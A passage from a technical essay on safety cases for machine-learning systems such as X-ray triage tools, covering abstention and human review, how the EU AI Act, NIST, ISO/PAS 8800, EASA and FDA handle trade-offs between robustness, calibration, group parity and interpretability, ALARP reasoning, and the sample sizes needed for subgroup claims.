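| System error | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The gap is 0.8 points, which is the difference in referral rates (0.20) multiplied by the difference in error rates (4 points). A safety case that reported only the model's 2% error rate would not show this gap.

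The gap alone doesn't show whether the clinic should refer fewer patients from group B, because that depends on whether the model or the reviewers would make more errors on the referred cases. If the model would have been wrong on 20% of the referred cases in both groups, the error without referral would be 2.9% for A and 6.5% for B. Referral would lower both error rates and narrow the gap between them from 3.6 points to 0.8. But if the model is underconfident about group B and would have been wrong on only 4% of its referred cases, B's error without referral would be 2.5%, and referral raises it. To distinguish these situations, the developer has to compare the model with the reviewers on the same referred cases, group by group.

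Catching most of a model's errors may require referring many cases for human review. *SpatialUQ* (2026) tests an uncertainty score on chest X-rays. Referring the 4.3% of X-rays with the most uncertain results caught 640 failures, about a tenth of the total. To catch 30% of failures, a clinic would have to refer about 15% of its X-rays, based on the precision reported at that level.

Referrals can also rise just when the model becomes less reliable. Suppose a clinic takes 400 films a day and refers 10% of them to a radiologist, who spends five minutes on each referred film, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. If a new scanner raises the referral rate to 30%, the review takes 10 hours. The radiologist has to hurry or leave films until the next day, and patients in every group lose some of the protection that the safety case claims.

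Human reviewers face constraints other than time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions operators who lack the information or authority to intervene, and Habli and colleagues describe workplaces where staff don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. A developer should therefore test reviewers under the workload they would face after a fault.

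In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) object that abstention gives some people a fast, AI-assisted decision while others wait longer for an unaided human one. Poor calibration within a group can make more of its members wait. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show reviewers every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They argue that this is easier to defend under British equality law, but acknowledge that it may not improve decisions, because reviewers might still defer to a flagged answer, as people often do with AI advice.

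### Missing answers in use

All these arrangements are hard to check once a system is in use, because nobody knows the right answer for most cases. FAME's designers plan to collect the failures that the monitor detects and use them to improve the system. But the pedestrians labelled as statues would be missing from that collection, because the monitor didn't detect them as failures. Yang and Wang could find these failures because they knew where the simulated pedestrians were.

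Abstention has the same weakness, because reviewers see only the referred cases and so don't find the confident mistakes that make abstention dangerous for some groups. The Singapore clinic avoids this because a radiologist reads every film by the next day. A clinic that dropped this second reading to save work would lose its main way of finding what the software misses.

Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the cases the model keeps, which takes less work. If the model is wrong on about 2% of them, the clinic needs about 750 cases from each group to estimate that rate to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. This would detect a large rise in errors but not a small gap between groups. For some decisions, a sample doesn't help at first. Sargeant and colleagues point out that when a bank assesses a loan, the outcome it wants to predict hasn't happened yet, so a reviewer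 has no better access to the right answer than the model does.

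## What standards and regulators require when properties conflict

When robustness, calibration, group parity and interpretability conflict, regulators mostly leave the developer to decide how to manage the model's weaknesses. None of the main instruments states how much calibration a developer may give up for robustness, or how large a gap between groups is too large. The instruments differ in who checks the decision and what the developer has to write down.

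| Instrument | Who decides | Test | Written record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, with an outside check for some systems | Remaining risks are acceptable and the measures are in balance | Decisions about any trade-off | Law, but the high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| NIST framework (US) | The organisation building or using the system | The decision is transparent and justifiable | No fixed document | Voluntary, under revision |
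| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | The carmaker and its suppliers | The AI doesn't add unacceptable risk to the vehicle | An assurance argument | Published specification |
| EASA guidance (aircraft) | The applicant, subject to EASA's agreement | The system meets the objectives for its level | Evidence for each objective | Guidance, with formal rules proposed |
| FDA review (US medical devices) | The FDA, on the maker's evidence | The device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already sold | Test results and, if the maker wants one, a change plan | Law, with guidance on the details |

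### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for listed uses such as recruitment. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to consider how the measures for different requirements interact and to reach "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures". The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable.

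On a plain reading, the balance is between measures, so a provider can't drop a requirement altogether. It can accept somewhat less robustness to gain sensitivity, as long as both stay at an appropriate level. *Article 15*, on accuracy and robustness, doesn't quantify that level. *Recital 74*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, ties it to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so published measurements of how much adversarial training usually reduces accuracy would be relevant evidence.

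The four properties get uneven treatment:

| Property | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Resilience to errors and faults, with backups allowed as a means (Article 15). Attacks come under cybersecurity in the same article |
| Calibration | Not named, though Article 15 mentions "other relevant performance metrics" |
| Group parity | Providers examine their data for bias and correct it (Article 10) |
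| Interpretability | Users can interpret the output (Article 13), and the people overseeing the system can understand its limits and override it (Article 14) |

Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to record decisions about "any possible trade-off" made to comply with the requirements. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system and report accuracy for specific groups of people, but the Act sets no limit on the gap between groups.

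Article 9 requires the provider to define its metrics and thresholds before testing. A provider that complies couldn't try 20 models and then choose the measure on which its preferred model scores best. SMIRK's limit was 1% but appears as 3% in the results table, and that change would also need an explanation.

It is less clear how much money a provider must spend to reduce a risk. Article 9 calls for reduction as far as "technically feasible", which leaves out cost, but it covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of risk to the British standard of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which takes cost into account. Suppose a hospital's film archive could close a gap for women, but at ten times the project's budget. The provider might have to use the archive if cost is ignored,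 but not if it counts.

Outsiders do not always check how a provider has balanced these properties before a system is sold. Under *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including recruitment and critical infrastructure. Medical devices follow the procedure in device law, which involves an independent assessor, called a notified body, for the riskier devices.

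### Dates and unfinished standards

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

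For cars and aircraft, most of the Act applies only indirectly, through each sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into this category and required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law. The Commission can also exempt products from particular duties of the Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases, so a maker of X-ray software can't yet be sure which parts of the Act will apply to it.

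Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into requirements an engineer can test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, publish a standard, and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers.

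One standard supporting the EU AI Act, EN 18286, has been completed. It covers a provider's quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act. The Official Journal cited it in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard that matters most for trade-offs, prEN 18228 on risk management, is a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)), and the German consultation did not close until 11 November (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). A draft cybersecurity standard also went out for comment in May (CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026)).

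According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies may save time by skipping the final vote on a draft that gets enough support in consultation, and comments on it will wait for the next version. A standard could therefore give companies a presumption of conformity while known objections to it are unanswered.

### The NIST framework

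*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, addresses conflicts more directly. It warns that addressing characteristics one at a time "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", and names tensions between accuracy and robustness and between accuracy and interpretability. Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but in NIST's view, how to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and organisations should make that choice transparently and be able to justify it.

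NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This is a reason not to rank models by an average score. But NIST doesn't say how to tell which property is weakest when one is measured by expected calibration error and another by a gap in sensitivity between groups.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and its future treatment of fairness is uncertain. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, and a revised version is in progress. The 2023 text lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. A developer who cites the framework in a safety case should give the version.

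### Cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. A PAS (publicly available specification) requires less agreement than a full international standard. The properties it covers include robustness, generalisation and explainability. The developer identifies which properties are relevant to the vehicle's hazards, derives requirements from them, and presents an assurance argument. As in the similar AMLAS approach, a property with no link to a hazard leads to no requirement.

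A more general document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes by whether existing functional-safety standards can cover it. Existing standards can cover the first class. They can't fully cover the second, but the developer can identify the properties that matter and find methods to achieve them. For the third class, no known method is enough. The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor that does.

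EASA's 2024 guidance comes closest to ranking the properties. It uses "learning assurance" to mean evidence that the training data cover the operating domain and that the model will perform well on new inputs there. It treats explainability separately, and distinguishes what engineers and accident investigators need from what a pilot needs in flight. EASA accepts a monitor with a conventional backup as a remedy for some gaps in explainability, so an applicant with a good monitor can use a somewhat less interpretable model, but can't use the monitor to justify unfair treatment. EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025.

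### Where the demands pull apart

Checking whether a tool misses more disease in one ethnic group requires knowing each patient's ethnicity. EU data protection law tightly limits the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex or age. The Omnibus lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. Providers must not let any other party access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

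These conditions protect patients, but they make the result harder to check. An independent assessor may be unable to rerun the test on the same records. If the developer retrains the model a year later, the records that showed the old gap may be gone, and the developer would then have to justify collecting new ones.

The Omnibus also lets deployers use sensitive data, so a hospital could test a tool for parity on its own patients. This provision doesn't require such a test, although parity at the developer's hospital often fails to carry over to others. National Law Review reported in January 2026 that Europe's data protection authorities had asked to keep the condition that sensitive data be used only when strictly necessary. The final text keeps it for everyone.

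Retraining causes a different problem. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", and under the European Commission's *Recital 128* this includes a change that may affect compliance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives as an example retraining on new data that alters accuracy across subgroups, and suggests that regulators should also look for significant effects on bias, robustness or interpretability. So a developer who retrains a model to find more disease in women may have to seek approval again, precisely because the retraining worked. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer reassessments, supported the series in which the paper appeared.)

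Schnurr notes that under EU product guidance, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This helps less with a neural network than with a machine whose motor has been replaced, because retraining can change every output. A developer can seldom know that the model is still well calibrated without measuring it again.

The transition rules make the incentive worse. If a type of system is already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, they don't apply to it until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Suppose a company sells an X-ray tool in 2027 and discovers in 2029 that it misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men. If regulators count retraining as a significant design change, the company would take on the Act's full duties only if it retrained the tool to fix the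 gap. Medical-device law would apply either way.

### Plans for future changes

One answer is to get approval for certain changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan since December 2022, and it issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, all within the device's intended use.
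2. **Modification protocol.** It sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks for each change, and how it will deliver the update.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how one change affects another and what they all do together.

For example, the maker of an X-ray tool might plan to retrain it once a year on films from new scanners. The protocol could require a sensitivity of at least 90% in each sex, an ECE of at most 0.03, and a drop in sensitivity of at most 3 points on badly exposed films. If a retrained model raises sensitivity in women from 88% to 92% but has an ECE of 0.05, the maker can't release it. The maker can refit the temperature, rerun all the tests, and release the model if it passes. Rerunning all the tests would have caught the mistake at the fictional SiloBank, whose developers retrained for privacy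 and never repeated the fairness test.

If the maker tests ten yearly updates on the same films, it will gradually select models that happen to suit those films, and the pass marks will become less reliable. The protocol should therefore bring in fresh films. A plan also can't cover faults that nobody foresaw.

Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, and this explicitly includes changes to systems that keep learning in use. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly.

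Even a well-planned update to one system can cause problems in another that relies on its output. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The supplier of the first system recalibrates its model, as its plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly patients. If their scores fall, the second system will apply looser alarm limits to them, though nobody has validated it on the new scores. Better calibration could then lead staff to miss patients who are getting worse.

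Medical regulators also want to see results for subgroups. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI devices recommends reporting performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and across clinical sites. In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles recommending that users be told about a device's performance, limitations and known biases. Britain has no general AI law, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for Parliament. Medical-device rules are therefore the main ones that apply to a British X-ray tool.

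### Fixed thresholds or a justified argument

A regulator could set the numbers itself, for example by requiring every X-ray triage tool to catch 90% of collapsed lungs in each sex. Such a rule would be easy to understand and hard to argue around. Buyers could compare products, and a small company wouldn't have to guess what an assessor will accept. Schnurr wants guidance on modifications to include quantitative thresholds where feasible, for predictability, provided they don't favour one technology over another.

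A sensitivity threshold also needs a specified test. Suppose a tool must detect at least 90 of 100 collapsed lungs. A tool with a true sensitivity of 92% would fail about one time in six, and one with a true sensitivity of 88% would pass about one time in three. The regulator would also have to set the sample size and the required confidence, and choose films that resemble those from the clinics where the tool will be used.

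Badly chosen numerical requirements can do harm. A limit on the performance gap between men and women can encourage developers to close it by making the tool worse for the group it serves better, and a rule demanding every kind of parity at once would conflict with the impossibility result. A 90% minimum may be too lax for a tool that sends patients home unseen, but needlessly strict for one whose results a radiologist checks an hour later.

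This is the reason for goal-based regulation, in which the developer proposes the limits and defends them. This approach can account for the second reading, the local patients and the available alternatives, but it needs a reviewer who knows enough to reject a bad argument.

Regulators can combine fixed rules with written arguments. A fixed minimum sensitivity for each group makes sense, at least for one type of product with one well-understood use, because a developer can't meet it by making the tool worse for the better-served group. A written argument seems better for balancing the other properties, because the right balance depends too much on the setting for a single number. The AI Act currently leaves both to the provider, which sets its own thresholds under Article 9. Until the risk-management standard is finished, two companies could set minimum sensitivities of 80% and 95% for similar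 tools and each call its figure appropriate.

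## Choosing a model and justifying the choice

Developers rarely have one model that is best at everything. The table describes five invented X-ray models a developer might have to choose from. We treat each figure as exact for now, although in practice it would be an estimate from test films. The figures for the worst-served group are for clean scans.

| Model | Sensitivity, clean scans | Sensitivity, worst-served group | Sensitivity, degraded scans | Calibration error, worst group | False-positive rate |
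|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B, robust | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| C, robust and group-weighted | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| D, C recalibrated | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| E, readable | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The developer trained B to cope with degraded scans, such as blurred or badly exposed ones, and trained C the same way but with extra weight on the worst-served group. To make D, the developer corrected C's scores with one formula for all patients and applied the same formula to the threshold. The formula keeps the scans in the same order, so D flags exactly the scans that C flags, and only the calibration error changes.

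### Three ways to choose

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto set. D dominates C, so the developer can discard C. The other four stay because each beats every rival on at least one measure. With five measures, it is common for several models to remain, so the Pareto set usually shortens the list without settling the choice. Lucky test results can put a model into the Pareto set, so *FAIR* (2020) selects models on one dataset and reports their results on another.

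A developer can instead add the three sensitivities and subtract the two error measures, which gives B 2.52, D 2.50, A 2.49, C 2.47 and E 2.45. B comes first even though it misses 13% of the disease in its worst-served group, because its good results elsewhere make up for this. Hesse and colleagues' weighted quality score has the same weakness.

Changing the weights doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose the developer multiplies worst-group sensitivity by a weight before adding the scores. B ranks first if the weight is below about 1.67, D if it is between 1.67 and 2, and A if it is above 2. The developer would find it hard to explain to a regulator why the weight should be 1.8, which selects D, and not 2.2, which selects A.

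Some reasonable compromises can't have the highest weighted sum under any weights. Suppose three models have these sensitivities on clean and degraded scans: 95% and 80%, 85% and 90%, and 89% and 84%. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but their average is 90% and 85%, which beats the third on both measures. At least one of the first two therefore always has a higher weighted sum than the third. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) avoids this problem with the Chebyshev method, which selects the model whose largest weighted shortfall from the best available result on each measure is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls here are 10, 10 and 6 points, so the method selects the third model. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a version of the method to find the whole Pareto set. The developer still has to choose the weights, and with equal weights the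 method selects B from the five X-ray models.

The remaining approach is to set a minimum standard for each property and optimise whatever measure remains. Suppose sensitivity must be at least 0.92 on clean scans, 0.90 in the worst-served group and 0.85 on degraded scans, and calibration error may be at most 0.03. Only D passes, because A fails on degraded scans and calibration, B on the worst-served group and calibration, C on calibration, and E on all three sensitivities. If several models had passed, the developer could have chosen the one with the fewest false alarms. Rivas and Frank's parity budget is a limit of this kind, applied during training.

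Setting a limit for each property stops a good result on one from offsetting a bad result on another, but the limits are easy to manipulate. Model D meets three of the four limits exactly, and tightening any of those three by one point would leave no acceptable model. An assessor would reasonably suspect that the developer wrote the limits after seeing the results. Setting them before testing, as the AI Act requires, removes that suspicion but doesn't show that the limits are right.

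### Counting missed patients

To check the limits, the developer can count the patients each choice would harm. Of 1,000 sick patients with clean scans, D misses 80 and A misses 50. Of 1,000 with degraded scans, D misses 140 and A misses 220. D therefore misses 30 more on clean scans and 80 fewer on degraded ones. It misses fewer overall only if degraded scans make up more than 30/110, or about 27%, of sick patients' scans.

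| Patients missed per 1,000 sick | 10% of scans degraded | 20% degraded | 40% degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 84 | 118 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 86 | 92 | 104 |

B misses fewer patients than D at every mix, and it raises fewer false alarms. A developer therefore can't defend D by saying it finds the most disease, and has to justify choosing D by its calibration and its performance for the worst-served group.

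Suppose this group is the same for both models and makes up 20% of sick patients. Of 1,000 sick patients with clean scans, B misses 26 in the group and 44 outside it, while D misses 20 and 60. Compared with B, D finds disease in six more patients in the group but misses it in 16 more outside it.

False alarms make D harder to defend. If 5% of patients are sick and a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, D does less harm than A only when more than about 36% of scans are degraded. If a missed case is only nine times as bad, D does more harm than A whatever share of scans is degraded.

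Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, set out this kind of calculation in general form. The risk of using a model is the sum, over every situation and every output, of

probability of the situation × probability of the output in that situation × harm that results.

They applied it to X-rays of welds, comparing an inspector, a fully automated classifier and a hybrid. In the hybrid, an inspector checks a weld only if the classifier reports cracking or lack of penetration (metal that doesn't fill the joint), the two more serious defects. The table gives the expected cost per X-ray, including repairs and possible failures.

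| True state of the weld | Inspector | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper than the inspector only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. This calculation favours the inspector because it assumes that inspectors never make mistakes.

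The last row also shows how a small test affects the result. The classifier correctly identified all 60 test welds that lacked penetration. But 60 successes can't rule out a failure, so the calculation allows a 1 in 64 chance that the classifier will classify such a weld as sound. A failure costs about £97,500 on average, so this adds about £1,500 per weld, which is more than the difference between the classifier and the inspector.

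A minimum also needs to be linked to harm. Suppose the clinic doctor catches a third of the collapsed lungs that the software passes as normal, and the safety case allows at most 10% of patients with a collapsed lung to go home before a radiologist reads the film. The software may then miss up to 15% of collapsed lungs, since two-thirds of 15% is 10%, so the minimum sensitivity on degraded scans is 0.85. If the doctor turns out to catch only a fifth, the minimum rises to 0.875 and D no longer passes.

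### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

Meeting every minimum doesn't by itself satisfy the British duty to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). The legal test comes from a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of an underground mine road. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that an operator can reject a safety measure as too burdensome only if the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for "grossly", but it expects operators to spend more when the risk is greater. It doesn't consider whether a particular company can afford the measure.

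HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* describes an effective way to justify a design choice. The developer starts with the safest practicable option and moves to the next safest only after showing that the safer one is not reasonably practicable. The justification therefore has to mention the options the developer rejected.

The safest option for the X-ray models may be to use two of them together, which the table doesn't show. Habli and colleagues suggest that when different models do best in different conditions, a system could switch between them. Here, a quality check could send clean scans to A and degraded ones to B. If the check worked perfectly and 20% of scans were degraded, the pair would miss 64 patients per 1,000, compared with 92 for D. Both models would need recalibration, and the developer would have to measure sensitivity for each group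 on degraded scans, which the table also leaves out. But a developer who wants to use D still has to explain why the pair isn't reasonably practicable, and the expense of maintaining a second model may not be a sufficient reason.

Changing from B to D would move risk from some patients to others. When a safety measure does this and the hazard stays the same, HSE weighs the added risk against the benefit. Missed disease is the same hazard for everyone, so the change would count as six patients helped and 16 harmed. On that basis alone, the developer should choose B.

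D needs a separate limit on the risk to any one group. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), many industries use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and below it the operator must still reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. If the upper limit is missing 10% of disease in any group, B is unacceptable however well it does overall. This fits HSE's practice of assessing risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed.

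*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that the ALARP test can be too strict for new technology, because it demands further improvement even when the risk is already acceptable. It can also be too lax, because it may accept an immature technology that no practicable measure would make safe enough. An upper limit also helps with the second problem, since a developer can't then use such a technology merely because nothing better is available.

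Di Francesco and colleagues also estimate when more testing is worth paying for. For 100 X-rays of welds that lack penetration, perfect knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth at most £5,107, because it might show that a different inspection method is cheaper. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice. They would stop testing once it costs more than it is worth. That seems too early under HSE's rule, because a £6,000 cost is not grossly disproportionate to a £5,107 benefit.

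### Who bears the remaining risk

The PRAISE pattern, which supplies the ethical part of the BIG argument, is meant for choices like the one between B and D. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, ask the developer to fill in three matrices, covering the benefits, the remaining risks and the constraints on people's autonomy for each affected group. This table puts invented entries for D into one place, using the numbers for clean scans:

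| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the worst-served group | Faster report if flagged | 10% of disease missed (13% with B) | Little chance to refuse the software |
| Other patients | Faster report if flagged | 7.5% of disease missed (5.5% with B) | Little chance to refuse the software |
| Radiologists | Urgent films come first | False alarms on 15% of healthy patients (12% with B) | Software sets the order of work |
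| Clinic doctors | Immediate second opinion | Blame for following wrong advice | Managers chose the software |

The team then works through three steps:

1. It removes unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, no group that bears risk for a minimal benefit may go without compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained.
2. It checks that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.
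3. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains. They move back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the system until all of them can accept the result.

The standard is that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. The second step may favour D if the worst-served group already gets worse care. The third step may lead to a change that makes the choice easier, such as guaranteeing same-day readings of that group's films.

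This approach still leaves the weighing to judgement. The pattern doesn't specify how many patients outside the group may go undiagnosed for each one found inside it, and a different committee might choose B. Porter and colleagues accept that their framework is not an algorithm and that methods for measuring many of the benefits and harms don't exist yet. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Safety Paradox* that traditional cost-benefit methods may not suit harms that appear slowly or fall on people who don't share the benefits. They also note that the power to decide which outcomes matter lies outside traditional assurance frameworks.

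One reply is that a formula also needs judgement, because somebody has to choose the weight of 1.8, and the matrices at least show whom the choice affects. Porter and colleagues also recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person to keep powerful parties from dominating.

Some evidence suggests that the process leads to practical changes. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, applied the pattern to Dora, an automated assistant that phones British patients after cataract surgery and other treatment. Over four workshops, they found that the developer had examined the risks to patients more thoroughly than those to frontline clinicians, who might take the blame for a system they hadn't chosen. The team proposed offering patients a call from a person instead, giving them a number to call with concerns, and clarifying who is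 responsible for errors.

These were interim results from a team of researchers and company staff, and the wider workshops with patient representatives had not yet taken place. Kaas and colleagues also do not settle how to compare benefits and risks that have no common scale. The matrices reduce the disagreement over B and D to a few numbers, but somebody still has to decide whether helping six patients in the worst-served group justifies missing 16 others.

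### How many patients a claim needs

The figures for the five models would really be estimates. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 865 in each group. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives a comparable figure of 277 for a sensitivity of 86.7% and a margin of 4 points. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients.

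If 3.4% of films show a collapsed lung, as in the Boston collection, finding 865 cases takes about 25,400 films. At the Singapore clinic's rate of 587 films in ten weeks, collecting that many for men and again for women would take nearly 17 years. A developer would have to use positive films from many hospitals' archives and argue that they resemble the clinic's own. Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and recommends calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting.

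Even 865 cases wouldn't show that D meets its minimum of 90%, because a measured sensitivity of exactly 90% is compatible with a true one of 88%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. A safety case should take the pessimist's side, since the developer has to prove the claim. The pessimist accepts a minimum only if it is below

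measured value − 1.64 × √(measured value × (1 − measured value) / n).

With 865 cases and a measured sensitivity of 90%, the lower confidence bound is 88.3%. To support a claim of at least 90%, the measured sensitivity would have to be about 91.6%. D's developer could improve the model, or lower the claim to 88% and show that the hazard analysis still holds.

### Many comparisons and small groups

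Testing many groups makes false findings likely. If a model serves 20 groups equally well and the developer tests each for a gap at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%, assuming independent tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups, a gap must be significant at the 0.25% level. The correction limits false findings but also makes real gaps harder to detect, so a corrected test that finds no gaps is weak evidence of safety.

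The claim that every group meets a minimum doesn't need this correction. If one group truly falls short, it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing wrongly. But good models often fail. If each of eight groups has a 90% chance of passing, all eight pass only 43% of the time.

An audit with a large random sample can still miss a high failure rate in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails 15% of the time for 1% of people and 2% of the time for everyone else, when the limit is 5%. An audit of 400 randomly chosen cases passes this system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost always. The audit would need 31,200 cases to give a group of that size with an acceptable failure rate a good chance of passing its own test.

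Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine characteristics. *KAISEN* (2026) tests clinical risk models on 78 subgroups, half of which contain no more than about 308 patients. The smallest combined group, black patients without insurance, has 30 patients. In the paper's simulation, even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in sensitivity.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals also become unreliable in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that standard intervals for its measure were badly off in such groups and improved once groups reached about 200 patients. If a model finds all 30 sick patients in a group, the standard interval for its sensitivity has zero width, which implies that the model never misses a sick patient. The Wilson interval, a common alternative,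 runs from 89% to 100%.

If a group is too small, even the largest possible gap between it and other groups won't be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the minimum group size for differences in how often a model flags people. For example, if a model flags half of all patients, it will flag none of a group of four by chance one time in 16, so even that gap isn't significant at the 5% level.

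A developer shouldn't report such a group as passing. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the result unresolved and stating how large a gap the test could have detected. The developer can then collect more films, combine similar groups, or use other evidence, such as which features the model relies on and how the disease looks in those patients. A safety case could also require a human to read every film from an unresolved group, although referral may cause delays and errors.

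### Retesting after a change

Di Francesco and colleagues recommend reviewing the safety case after retraining, after operational changes and when monitoring reveals a problem, because the best option may have changed.

Even recalibration can affect patients. Suppose C flags films scored above 20%, and the correction that produces D turns a score of 20% into 14%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 14%, D flags the same films as C. But if the threshold stays at 20%, D misses the films that C scored slightly above 20%, so sensitivity falls even though the scores are more accurate.

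A developer should therefore recheck every property after any change, which the fictional SiloBank failed to do, but some checks take little work. After recalibration, the developer can run the old and new versions on a large set of unlabelled films to check that they make the same decisions. If all the decisions match, the old evidence on sensitivity and false alarms still applies, and only calibration needs new labelled films. After retraining, the developer can't use this shortcut and again needs hundreds of positive cases from each group.

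The safety case may need revision even if the model doesn't change. A misses fewer patients than B only while fewer than about 17% of sick patients' scans are degraded. If a hospital chose A when the share was 10%, and new portable machines then raise it to 20%, B would miss fewer patients. The hospital can notice this only if it keeps measuring the quality of its scans.
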